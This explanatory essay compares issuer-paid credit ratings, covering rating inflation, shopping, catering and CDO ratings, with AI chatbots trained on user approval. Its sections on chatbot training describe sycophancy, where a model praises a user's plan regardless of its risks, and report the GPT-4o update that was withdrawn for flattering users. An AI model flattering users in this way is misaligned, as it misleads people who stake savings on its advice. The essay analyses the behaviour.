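# Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings and AI Evaluators Trained on the People They Assess

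## How credit ratings are paid for and how AI advisers are trained

A credit rating is an opinion, usually given as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A company that wants to raise money by selling bonds normally pays a credit rating agency, such as Moody's or S&P, to grade them. Similarly, someone with $60,000 in savings might tell an AI chatbot about a plan to open a café and ask whether to put the money in. The agency and the chatbot are both evaluators, because people rely on their judgement to make decisions. In both cases, the party being judged can reward the evaluator. The company can bring its next bond issue to the same agency or take it elsewhere. The user can click a thumbs-up button, and the chatbot's developer can use those clicks to train later versions.

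Unlike a rating agency, a chatbot earns no money. Approval matters only because training makes approved kinds of answer more likely.

### The rating scale and the value of a high grade

S&P's main scale runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC, C and D, where D means the borrower has defaulted. Plus and minus signs divide the grades from AA to CCC, and each step, such as from A to A-, is called a notch. Moody's uses much the same scale with different lettering (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on). S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) presents the grades as a ranking. The agency considers an AA bond less likely to default than a BBB bond but assigns no exact probability to either. S&P grades the chance of default, while Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency, also consider how much lenders would lose, as the economist Lawrence White explains in *An Assessment of the Credit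 Rating Agencies* (2013).

The most important dividing line falls between BBB- and BB+. Bonds rated BBB- or better, at most nine notches below AAA, are investment grade. Bonds rated lower are speculative grade, or "junk".

An S&P analyst meets the company's managers, who may share non-public information, and then recommends a grade to a committee, which votes. The agency notifies the company and publishes the result. S&P Global Ratings keeps the staff who negotiate fees out of these committees, and compares this separation to the one between a newspaper's editors and its advertising department. Issuers still take part in the process, though. In the 1970s, a city that thought its grade unfair could bring new information and ask the committee to reconsider, according to a staff report on New York City's debt by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1977).

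A high grade is valuable to a borrower partly because of the information it gives lenders, who accept a lower interest rate from a borrower they think safe. Regulation adds value that a borrower would want even if no investor believed the rating. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) traces this regulatory value to 1936, when US bank regulators barred banks from holding "speculative investment securities", as determined by "recognized rating manuals". State insurance regulators later tied insurers' capital requirements to ratings. Capital is an institution's own money, which absorbs losses, and a lower-rated bond requires more of it, making the bond more expensive to hold.

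In 1975 the SEC extended the practice to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Its rules already made these firms count some assets at less than full value when calculating their capital. The new rule based the size of that discount, for some securities, on grades from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021) uses the SEC's archive to show that several SEC staff thought ratings too flawed for official endorsement and preferred market prices. The SEC adopted the rule anyway, and in March 1976 it named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the recognised agencies.

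Congress told federal agencies in 2010 to remove ratings from their rules, but state insurance regulators still rely on them. Their national association, the NAIC, converts a recognised agency's grade into the official designation that insurers use for reporting and reserving, although it no longer does this for mortgage-backed securities, according to NAIC's *Rating Agencies*. A notch at the investment-grade line can therefore be worth a good deal to a borrower, because it can determine whether whole classes of institution may buy the bond, or can afford to.

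### From investors' manuals to issuers' fees

In April 1909 John Moody published the first ratings, in a volume that sorted railroad bonds into letter grades, and sold it to investors. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that the railroads paid nothing and no rule referred to the grades. Three competitors entered on the same terms between 1916 and 1924, and for about sixty years investors paid for ratings, an arrangement known as the investor-pays model.

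Around 1970 the agencies switched to charging issuers, the borrowers who sell the bonds. Moody's began charging for corporate ratings in October 1970. S&P followed in July 1974, and its ratings then rose to match Moody's, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). Smith and Wright say the industry switched in steps between 1968 and 1970, which does not fit the S&P date. The agencies may have begun charging for municipal bond ratings earlier, which could explain part of the gap.

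Why the agencies switched is still unsettled. One explanation is that fast photocopiers were coming into general use, and the agencies may have feared that investors would read a friend's copy of the rating manual instead of buying their own. Economists call this free-riding. Investors can also free-ride on bond prices, because trading on a rating moves the bond's price and others can then infer the rating without paying for it. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, add that an agency funded by subscriptions gains by keeping its information out of prices, since information already in the price is harder to sell. In Cole and Cooley's formal model, from *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023), charging investors is efficient if the agency can overcome free-riding, but otherwise the agency produces too little information.

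A second explanation is that regulation required banks and insurers to use grades from recognised agencies, so issuers needed those grades too and would pay for them. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The bank rule was more than thirty years old by 1970, so White has to suppose that the agencies noticed their advantage "belatedly". The SEC's 1975 rule cannot have caused the switch, because Moody's and S&P were both charging corporate issuers before the SEC adopted it, though it may well have helped the new model to last.

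White lists two more possible explanations. The first is that the railroad company Penn Central's bankruptcy in 1970 frightened bond investors, which gave sound borrowers a reason to pay to prove they were sound. But the same fright should have made investors more willing to pay too. The second is that ratings, like newspapers, serve two groups of customers. A newspaper can charge its readers, its advertisers or both, and the share each group pays sometimes changes for no deep reason.

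The photocopying and regulation explanations seem compatible, since photocopying would explain why income from investors looked fragile and regulation would explain why issuers were willing to replace it. The new income also paid for a great deal of work. Smith and Wright cite the economic historian Richard Sylla, who counted only a "handful" of analysts at the leading agencies before the change, compared with 800 at S&P and 560 at Moody's by 1995. Issuers' fees also allow an agency to publish its ratings for free, whereas a subscription service has to keep them from non-subscribers. By 2013 only one recognised agency, Egan-Jones, still charged only investors.

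### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the text that came next more probable. Nobody grades advice at this stage. The resulting model can continue a paragraph about opening a café, but given a question, it may produce more questions instead of answering.

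Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of example conversations with good answers, many written by people. After this, the model's output reads as a reply.

Preference training comes next, and it is here that approval enters. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe. Paid crowd-workers see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

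1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to about 88 per cent. The chatbot then generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers have another AI system make some of the comparisons instead of the crowd-workers.

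The formula has no term for truth. Accuracy raises an answer's score only to the extent that the people comparing answers notice and prefer it. In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid this problem by checking answers automatically and rewarding the correct ones. They can't check answers to the café question this way, because the business may take years to succeed or fail.

Once a chatbot is in public use, its developer can add a user feedback signal, which measures approval from the people receiving the advice through thumbs-up clicks, votes between answers or continued use. Unlike a crowd-worker comparing two replies about a café, the user who asked for the advice has a café in mind and savings at stake. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the updated model flattered users.

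That failing is called sycophancy, which means that an AI system tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Being polite or agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Suppose the café's projected rent would take up half its sales. A chatbot is sycophantic if it warns about the rent when the question is neutral but praises the same figures once the user mentions having dreamed of the café for years.

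### Who plays which part

Every judgement by an evaluator involves three roles. The assessed party is the one the evaluator judges, or whose debt or plan it judges. The rewarding party gives the evaluator fees or approval. The relying party acts on the judgement and bears the loss if it is wrong. Payment arrangements differ in how they combine these roles. The table includes private letter ratings bought by insurance companies. An agency shows a private letter rating only to its buyer and a few others.

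| Arrangement | Assessed party | Giver of the reward | Relying party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays rating | Borrower selling the bonds | The same borrower, through fees | Investors who buy the bonds |
| Investor-pays rating | Borrower selling the bonds | Investors, through subscriptions | The same investors |
| Private letter rating bought by an insurer | Borrower whose debt the insurer holds | The insurer, through fees | The insurer's regulator and its policyholders |
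| Chatbot trained on user approval | User with a plan | The same user, through clicks, votes or continued use | The same user |

Under investor-pays, the people who pay for a grade are also the ones who lose if it is inaccurate, which ought to favour accuracy but does not guarantee it. An investor who already owns a bond would like its grade to be high, while one who is about to buy may prefer it low. The SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* describes this conflict alongside the better-known one under issuer-pays. The insurer in the third row always has a reason to want a high grade, because it can then hold less capital against the debt.

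The chatbot's user fills all three roles at once. This is not necessarily the safest of the four arrangements, even though nobody has a stronger interest in good advice than the person whose savings depend on it. The user clicks a minute after the reply, a year or more before the café's accounts can show whether the advice was good.

### Inflation, shopping and catering

Rating inflation means grades that are systematically higher than the risk warrants, whatever the cause. A single default does not establish inflation, because even AAA bonds sometimes default. If 100 bonds all deserve BBB, an agency that mistakenly gives ten of them BBB+ and ten BBB- is imprecise, but its errors cancel out. An agency that gives twenty BBB+ and none BBB- has inflated its grades.

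Rating shopping can produce this outcome without any agency doing anything wrong. A company shows its bond to three agencies, which honestly arrive at A-, BBB+ and BBB, and it publishes only the A-. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this selection in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. As a simple illustration, suppose each opinion is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one notch. The best of three opinions will then average about 0.85 of a notch above the truth. If the errors are twice as large, as they might be for a complicated security, the gap grows to 1.7 notches. More competition among agencies widens the gap, because the best of five opinions tends to be higher than the best of three.

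In rating catering, the evaluator relaxes its own standard to win or keep business. For example, an agency's usual method might rate a bond BBB, but after the company hints that it may go elsewhere next time, the agency adopts a more optimistic assumption about future sales that raises the rating to A-. Sangiorgi and Spatt use "rating inflation" only for catering and treat shopping separately. They note that the bias from shopping would disappear if issuers or agencies had to disclose every preliminary rating. This disclosure would do little about catering, because the only rating available is already too high.

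A person who shows the café plan to three chatbots and shares only the most encouraging reply with a spouse is acting like an issuer shopping for ratings. A chatbot that has become more likely to give encouraging replies through training on user approval is closer to a rating agency that caters to issuers, though this can happen without anyone at the developer deciding to relax a standard.

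## Corporate and municipal bonds: what changed when issuers began to pay

For almost four years, until July 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged only investors. Both agencies rated many of the same bonds in those years, so economists can compare the two payment models directly.

Jiang and colleagues studied corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P graded the same bonds lower on average than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which closed the gap. That is equivalent to raising one bond in five by a whole category. They estimate that this lowered the yield, the annual return that lenders receive, by roughly 10 basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point, and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices, which implies a bond of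 about $51 million.

### Why Moody's grades serve as a control

A plain before-and-after comparison of S&P's grades would prove little. The United States was in recession in 1974, and the companies selling bonds that year differed from those selling them in 1971. But Moody's graded the same bonds through the same recession, and it had already changed its payment model. The effect of the switch can therefore be estimated as

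(S&P's grade − Moody's grade, after July 1974) − (S&P's grade − Moody's grade, before July 1974).

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The borrower's condition cancels within each bracket because both agencies are rating the same bond. Subtracting one bracket from the other removes any lasting difference in method. If S&P had always rated debt more harshly, for example, that harshness would appear in both brackets and cancel.

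The remaining explanations involve something that changed at one agency but not the other around 1974. The new fees are the obvious candidate, though S&P could also have revised its methods or hired different analysts that year. Jiang and colleagues report that S&P's grades rose only on bonds likely to bring it a higher fee or bonds of lower credit quality, which makes those alternatives less likely. A general change of method might well have affected weak borrowers more than strong ones, but it is hard to see why its effect would have depended on the size of the fee.

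The comparison measures S&P's grades only against Moody's. It therefore shows that S&P moved towards the agency that issuers were already paying, but not which agency's grades had been closer to the real risk of default.

### The level of grades and their ranking

Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and is much more favorable to issuer-pay. Its premise is that a company with a contract has more reason to share non-public information with its rating agency. If so, issuer-paid grades should contain more information, and Bonsall finds several signs that they did. More optimistic grades from an issuer-paid agency predicted higher future profits. Differences between issuer-paid and investor-paid grades were associated with narrower bid-ask spreads. The spread is the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a bond,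 and it tends to widen when dealers fear that others know more than they do. Most importantly, issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to investor-paid agencies.

The two studies measure different properties of the grades, so this result can be consistent with that of Jiang and colleagues. The level is how high the grades are on average, compared with what the risk warrants. The ranking is how well they order borrowers from most to least likely to repay. One can improve while the other gets worse, as in this invented example of four companies.

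| Company | Grade the risk warrants | Grade when investors pay and the agency sees only public accounts | Grade when issuers pay and also share private forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | A- | A- | A |
| X | BBB | BBB- | BBB+ |
| Y | BBB- | BBB | BBB |
| Z | BB+ | BB+ | BBB- |

When investors pay, the agency's grades are right on average but put X and Y in the wrong order. Once issuers pay, the agency ranks the bonds correctly but sets every grade one notch too high. The issuer-paid grades would help an investor choose between X and Y, but they would mislead an insurer that is not allowed to buy junk bonds, because the extra notch lifts Z to investment grade.

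Even a uniform upward shift in ratings can do harm, because not everyone will know to subtract a notch. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, explain that the least sophisticated investors probably need ratings most and are the least able to notice that a grade's meaning has changed. Regulations and contracts that refer to grades are also slow to change.

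Some common measures of rating quality ignore how high the grades are overall. One is the accuracy ratio, which *Investor Attention in Opaque Muni Markets* (Cornaggia, 2019) uses to compare types of debt. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the bonds from lowest grade to highest and records how quickly the eventual defaults accumulate along the ranking. If the grades are good, most of the defaults come early. Random grades score about zero, and perfect ones score close to 0.5. *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* (InvestmentNews) reports scores, based on Moody's data, of 0.44 for municipal bonds, 0.40 for corporate bonds and only 0.16 for securities backed by assets such as mortgages and credit cards. Raising every bond's grade by one notch would not change these scores, so a good score is no evidence against inflation.

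Bonsall's explanation probably accounts for only part of the rise in S&P's grades. Private information should include bad news as well as good, so it explains a better ranking more easily than a higher average. It could raise the average if S&P had previously given companies lower grades because it lacked information about them, or if companies with good news were the most willing to share it. Both possibilities are plausible and fit the finding that weaker borrowers gained, since outsiders usually find those borrowers harder to judge. Private information explains the link with fees less well. Most likely, S&P learned more about its clients and also became somewhat more generous to those who mattered most to its income.

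Bonsall has since gone further in defending the issuer-pays model. In Penn State's summary of a later paper with the accounting professor Karl Muller and others, Bonsall says that "agencies are acting responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain". How well reputation restrains an agency depends on what the agency stands to lose, which changed in the late 1990s.

### Fitch's growing market share

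After issuers began to pay for ratings in 1974, Fitch's expansion made it easier for them to take their business to another agency. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten of the bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997, and about a third by 2007. It grew partly by merging with other agencies, and much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate its average share rose from 17 per cent in 1995–2000 to 42 per cent in 2001–06, while in air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent.

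Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to test whether S&P and Moody's graded differently where Fitch had become a stronger rival. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. A rise of about 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with company ratings that were 0.19 of a notch higher on average, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch. The estimate fell to one in nine, with weaker statistical support, when they tracked the same companies over time and adjusted for 18 accounting measures. For individual bonds, it was one in 17. These modest effects were larger for companies with a lot of debt, which have more to gain from a good grade.

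Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, about 13 per cent, a company that S&P rated as junk was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as one it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had about 31 per cent, the ratio was 2.2. Higher ratings across the board could explain part of that fall, because moving weak companies up to investment grade raises that group's default rate. Bond yields provide a cleaner test of how well ratings ranked companies by risk. After accounting for other known influences on yields, ratings explained 14 per cent of the remaining variation where Fitch's share was low and 8 per cent where it was high. A uniform rise of one notch would not have caused that drop. So here, unlike in Bonsall's results for the 1970s, ratings seem to have become both more generous and worse at ranking companies by risk.

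The default figures rest on fewer than 200 defaults. Fitch also did not choose its industries at random, and might have grown fastest where grades were rising anyway or where companies were hard to judge. Becker and Milbourn find little sign of either. Fitch's share had no consistent relationship with an industry's borrowing or profits, and company accounts predicted defaults about as well where Fitch's share was large as where it was small. They also find that bonds rated by Fitch tended to have slightly lower grades from S&P and Moody's, perhaps because disappointed issuers wanted another opinion. That pattern would make an increase in grades harder to detect.

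As a further check, they replaced Fitch's actual share with a prediction based only on its 1995 share, which later events could not have influenced. The estimated effect grew to about half of all bonds moving up a notch, but it varied so much between versions of the test that they advise against relying on its size.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that these results arose because competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. Rating shopping is a poor explanation because S&P and Moody's rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. A company could add a rating from Fitch but could not suppress a low one from S&P.

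Their finding on the level of grades is disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. The effect had already shrunk to one company in nine in the stricter version of the original test, so the evidence that competition inflated ordinary corporate ratings is suggestive at best.

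### Moody's after its stock listing

Moody's was a division of the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separate, publicly traded company. Issuers paid for its ratings before and after the split, but afterward the people running the agency gained more directly from extra revenue.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, compared the initial grades that Moody's and S&P gave to the same new corporate bonds. S&P is a good control because it remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill when Moody's went public. Moody's was on average 0.302 notches stricter than S&P for the 5,722 bonds issued in 1995–99, but 0.286 notches more generous for the 2,783 issued in 2001–05. This 0.588-notch swing was worth about 13 basis points of yield, or $260,000 a year on an average bond. The economists found no matching change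 in S&P's grades, so the gap did not come from S&P becoming stricter.

The swing was larger for clients who mattered more to Moody's, including frequent issuers of corporate bonds, financial companies and large issuers of securities built from pools of loans. Moody's also became less accurate relative to S&P, measured by both actual defaults and a standard estimate of default risk. This is evidence against the idea that Moody's had simply learned more about its clients, which was Bonsall's explanation for the higher grades of the 1970s.

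Kedia and colleagues considered several other explanations. Fitch was expanding at the same time, but the swing also appeared in the industries where Fitch's position had changed least. Recoveries after default had not changed. If they had risen, that could have justified higher grades from Moody's but not from S&P, which grades only the chance of default. The listing also does not look like a response to trouble in the rating business, since Dun & Bradstreet had already separated several other divisions as part of a general restructuring.

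The new company rewarded executives for growth, with targets for 2001 and 2002 of 12.5 per cent increases in revenue and operating income and 15 per cent in earnings per share. The chief executive's holding grew from about 178,000 shares at the end of 2000 to about 396,000 two years later. Mark Froeba, a former Moody's employee, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that compliant analysts received better reviews, promotions and bonuses than uncooperative ones. Raymond McDaniel, who became chief executive in 2005, told the same inquiry that the listing had made no particular difference to the culture.

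Kedia and colleagues connect the change to a well-known incentive problem in economics. An analyst has to bring in business and also grade accurately. The firm can measure revenue every quarter, but a grade may take years to prove right or wrong. If the firm strengthens rewards across the board, analysts shift their effort towards bringing in business. This account is plausible, but the study rests on one agency's listing. As Kedia and colleagues acknowledge, something else that affected Moody's more than S&P could have produced the same pattern.

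Pressure from clients can also delay downgrades. Herpfer and Maturana's *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) finds that agencies are slower to downgrade a company when the downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, and that the delay is longer for their most profitable clients. The problem has therefore continued beyond the 1970s and the years just before the financial crisis.

### Whether higher grades bring in more fees

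All of these studies test whether an agency that depends on issuers gives higher grades. A feedback loop also requires that higher grades bring the agency more money, which is harder to test. Agencies rarely disclose their fees, and a complicated bond may legitimately cost more to rate, so simply comparing fees with grades would mix up payment for leniency with payment for work.

Until April 2010, Moody's and Fitch graded US municipal bonds, which cities, states and other public bodies sell, on a harsher scale than the one they used for companies and countries. That month they moved municipal bonds to the other scale, changing many grades at once for reasons unrelated to any borrower's finances. For example, Moody's raised California from Baa1 to A1 and Puerto Rico from Baa3 to A3, three notches each (Goodwin, *Fitch and Moody's Recalibrate Ratings*, 2010). Moody's said that the new grades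 did not reflect a change in its opinion of credit quality, according to Foley & Lardner's *Municipal Securities Issuers May Need to File Material Event Notices*. S&P, which said it had always used a single scale, made no such change.

In *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?*, Beatty, Gillette and colleagues (2019) used this recalibration to test whether issuers reward agencies for higher ratings. The recalibration had raised the ratings of more than half a million bonds without the bonds becoming any safer, and S&P again provided a comparison. Fee data were available in Texas and California, where public bodies collect them. The researchers found that Moody's and Fitch earned larger fees and gained market share after the recalibration.

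Issuers had a practical reason to reward the new grades. Earlier research that Beatty and colleagues cite found that yields fell on the recalibrated bonds, especially those likely to be held by small investors. By a conservative estimate, the old scale had cost municipalities an extra $1 billion in interest. *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*, which also examines the recalibration, notes evidence that investors took the higher grades to mean lower risk, although the risk had not changed. Moody's had publicly explained the change, but investors still did not fully adjust for it. This is good evidence for Becker and Milbourn's warning that some investors cannot follow a shift in the overall level of ratings.

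Municipal borrowers seldom default, and their old grades may have been too low compared with those of companies, so the recalibration was not necessarily inflation. The study shows that issuers paid more to the agencies whose grades had risen, and chose them more often, even though the increase reflected no new information about the issuers' finances. It doesn't show that Moody's or Fitch made the change to earn more, but an agency can learn that higher grades bring in more business without any corrupt intention.

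S&P changed its own municipal rating criteria a few years later. By August 2014 it was raising many municipal grades and widening its lead over Moody's in that market, according to Bond Case Briefs (2014). Jeff Previdi, an S&P analyst who worked on the new criteria, said that the agency did not control which ratings issuers chose to use. The sequence fits the feedback loop, but unlike with the 2010 change, the effect of higher grades can't be cleanly separated from other changes in the market.

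Higher fees also go with higher grades on individual bonds. The city of Farmers Branch, Texas, sold two bond issues of $6.5 million each in 2013, and both times the agency that charged more gave the higher grade. On one, S&P charged $12,000 and gave AA+, while Moody's charged $7,150 and gave Aa2, one notch lower. On the other, Moody's charged $13,600 and gave Aa1, while S&P charged $5,750 and gave AA, also one notch lower. Cornaggia, who uses this example, suggested in 2019 that the general link between fees and grades probably reflected extra work. Many municipalities had once bought insurance that gave their bonds the insurer's AAA grade. When the financial crisis ruined the insurers' ratings, agencies had to look more closely at the borrowers.

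Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023) found in *Rating Agency Fees* that, after adjusting for how complex each bond was to analyse, unexpectedly expensive ratings were more likely to be downgraded later and unexpectedly cheap ones were more likely to be upgraded. If higher fees bought more careful work, the expensive ratings should have lasted at least as well as the cheap ones. Issuers that had lost access to AAA insurance accounted for the relationship. They had just lost a top grade and had the most reason to pay for a good one. The result is striking because municipal bonds are the least lucrative kind of debt for the agencies and Texas requires the fees to be public.

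### Coverage by an agency that investors pay

Unlike Fitch, the small agency Egan-Jones is paid by investors and doesn't compete with S&P for issuers' fees, but its grades can make a generous S&P grade stand out. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, tested whether this affects S&P's ratings. Egan-Jones began covering companies at different times, so Xia could compare S&P's ratings of each company before and after that coverage began. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the company's credit risk. Its rating changes also carried more information, and CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014) notes that the market reacted to them more strongly.

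Egan-Jones presumably chose companies that interested its subscribers, and growing interest from investors might have made S&P more attentive anyway. Still, the result is the reverse of what Becker and Milbourn found for Fitch, and a natural explanation is the difference in who pays the new agency. Issuers can take their business to a second agency that they pay, while investors can use one that they pay to check the first agency's ratings.

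This doesn't require the investor-paid agency to be better at grading. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced consistently stricter or more accurate grades. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its grades more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once. But such a comparison can only use companies that both agencies cover, and if Xia is right, Egan-Jones had already made S&P more careful in grading those companies.

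## Mortgage-era CDOs: how competition for issuers inflated ratings

A bank putting together a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, has more control over its credit rating than a company has over its own, because the bank designs the product being rated, while a company can't easily make itself safer. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, a bank could run a draft through the agency's own software, change the design until the result was close to what it wanted, and argue with the agency about the remaining difference.

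A CDO is a company that exists only to own a pool of debts, such as corporate loans or slices of mortgage-backed securities. It pays for the pool by selling notes in layers called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose a $1 billion pool supports $750 million of senior notes, $170 million of middle notes and $80 million of equity. The first $80 million of losses falls on the equity and the next $170 million on the middle notes, so the senior noteholders lose nothing until losses pass $250 million.

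The safety of the senior notes depends heavily on whether the debts default together. Suppose two loans each have a 10 per cent chance of default, and a note loses money only if both default. The note has a 1 per cent chance of a loss if the defaults are independent, but a 10 per cent chance if the loans always default together. Agencies expressed the tendency to default together as a number, the default correlation, and a low assumed correlation allowed banks to build AAA notes out of much weaker debts.

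*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. The debts in the pools had an average rating of BB+, just below investment grade, but 84.1 per cent of the CDOs' rated notes by value were AAA. The share among ordinary corporate bonds was 11.6 per cent.

Many of these ratings were later cut. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities in November 2007 alone, with 500 tranches downgraded by more than ten notches. CDOs built from mortgage bonds and other asset-backed securities (ABS CDOs) accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion in write-downs they tallied at banks, insurers and asset managers.

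### How a bank obtained its ratings

The agencies gave banks their rating software for free, so a bank's structuring team usually knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. The team sent an outline of the deal to one or more agencies. At each agency, a business manager passed the outline to an analytical manager, and their two groups decided whether to take the job.

The analysts then estimated how much of the pool might default in a very bad scenario. They began with the highest chance of default that the agency allowed for each grade, which at Fitch was 0.08 per cent for a seven-year AAA note. They used a computer simulation to generate thousands of possible outcomes for the pool from the assumed default rates and correlations. From these outcomes they found the scenario default rate, the level of losses that the pool would exceed with only that probability. If it was 30 per cent,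 the model supported AAA notes worth up to 70 per cent of the pool.

In a second simulation, the bank modelled the CDO's cash flows under different interest rates, recovery rates and timings of default. This gave the break-even default rate, the largest share of the pool that could default without the senior notes missing a payment. The notes qualified for AAA if the break-even rate was higher than the scenario default rate. In an example from Griffin and Tang, the break-even rate was 30.72 per cent and the scenario default rate was 30 per cent, so the notes qualified by less than one percentage point.

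With margins this thin, small changes in the assumptions mattered, and the assumptions were negotiable. The CDO had often not yet bought all its assets, so the analysts had to work from a description of the planned purchases. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) describes how bankers pressed analysts for higher grades. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could share selected parts of one agency's preliminary results with another.

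If the bank and the agency still disagreed, the bank could change the size of the tranches. It could also pay a small fee to break the contract and take the deal to another agency, and investors would not learn about the first agency's opinion. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team that rated ABS CDOs in the United States, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he refused only one deal in that job. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings it needed. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, told the inquiry that banks threatened to drop an agency to pressure it on whatever point was in dispute.

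Companies selling ordinary bonds had less leverage, because they could not suppress a low grade from S&P or Moody's.

### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang compared the results of one agency's model for all 916 CDOs with the notes that banks actually sold. They later identified the agency as S&P. On average, the model supported AAA notes worth 63.4 per cent of the CDO, but the actual AAA share was 75.5 per cent. The difference, which they call the adjustment, averaged 12.1 percentage points and was positive for 84 per cent of the CDOs.

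The riskiest pools received the largest adjustments. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest AAA shares under the model, the model supported an average of 42.6 per cent and the agency allowed 69.4 per cent. In the fifth with the highest, the share was 85.3 per cent and the average adjustment was close to zero. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if every CDO ended up about three-quarters AAA, those with low model results would automatically show large adjustments. But such uniformity is suspicious when the pools differed so much in risk.

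An adjustment can be legitimate. Agencies had always said that a committee decided the grade and could consider factors the model left out, such as the manager's experience, insurance on the notes or access to emergency credit. Griffin and Tang found that these three factors together explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. Extra collateral should have justified larger adjustments, but it was associated with smaller ones. The same was true of stronger results in the cash-flow simulation, which they could check for 408 of the CDOs.

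CDOs with large adjustments performed worse than others with the same grade. Griffin and Tang's estimates imply that an extra ten percentage points of adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by July 2009 by 21 to 38 per cent, depending on what else they controlled for. If the adjustments had reflected something the committees knew but the economists could not measure, these CDOs should have performed at least as well as the others.

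However, Griffin and Tang's figures for the four main kinds of CDO show that the adjustments do not explain why some kinds collapsed while others mostly survived.

| Assets in the pool | Average adjustment (percentage points) | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities | 8.1 | 78.6% |
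| Notes from other CDOs | 14.7 | 63.0% |

CDOs of corporate loans received twice the adjustment of CDOs built from mortgage securities, but agencies downgraded far fewer of the corporate CDOs. The mortgage CDOs failed mainly because the model's assumptions were wrong. A national fall in house prices affects all the homes behind a pool of mortgage securities, even if the pool looks diversified because the homes are in different places. According to *Ten Years of Evidence*, Griffin's (2020) review of research on the crisis, agencies assumed default correlations of only about 0.01 to 0.02 for CDOs. The adjustments made AAA tranches larger than even this overly optimistic model justified.

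Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, the agency tested most AAA tranches against the default rate it had published for AA. This added only about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share. For the lowest grades, the agency used stricter default rates than it had published, so the discrepancy looks more like a mistake than a favour to banks. But the looser standards covered about 95 per cent of the rated notes by value.

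In the published 2012 version of their paper, Griffin and Tang conclude that once they accounted for both the adjustments and the wrong default rate, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. BBB is eight notches below AAA and one notch above the lowest investment grade.

### Two teams in the same agency

A ratings team gave each CDO its initial rating, dealt with the bank and helped bring in business. After the CDO sold its notes, a separate surveillance team monitored it using the same model. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang compared the two teams' assumptions for 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

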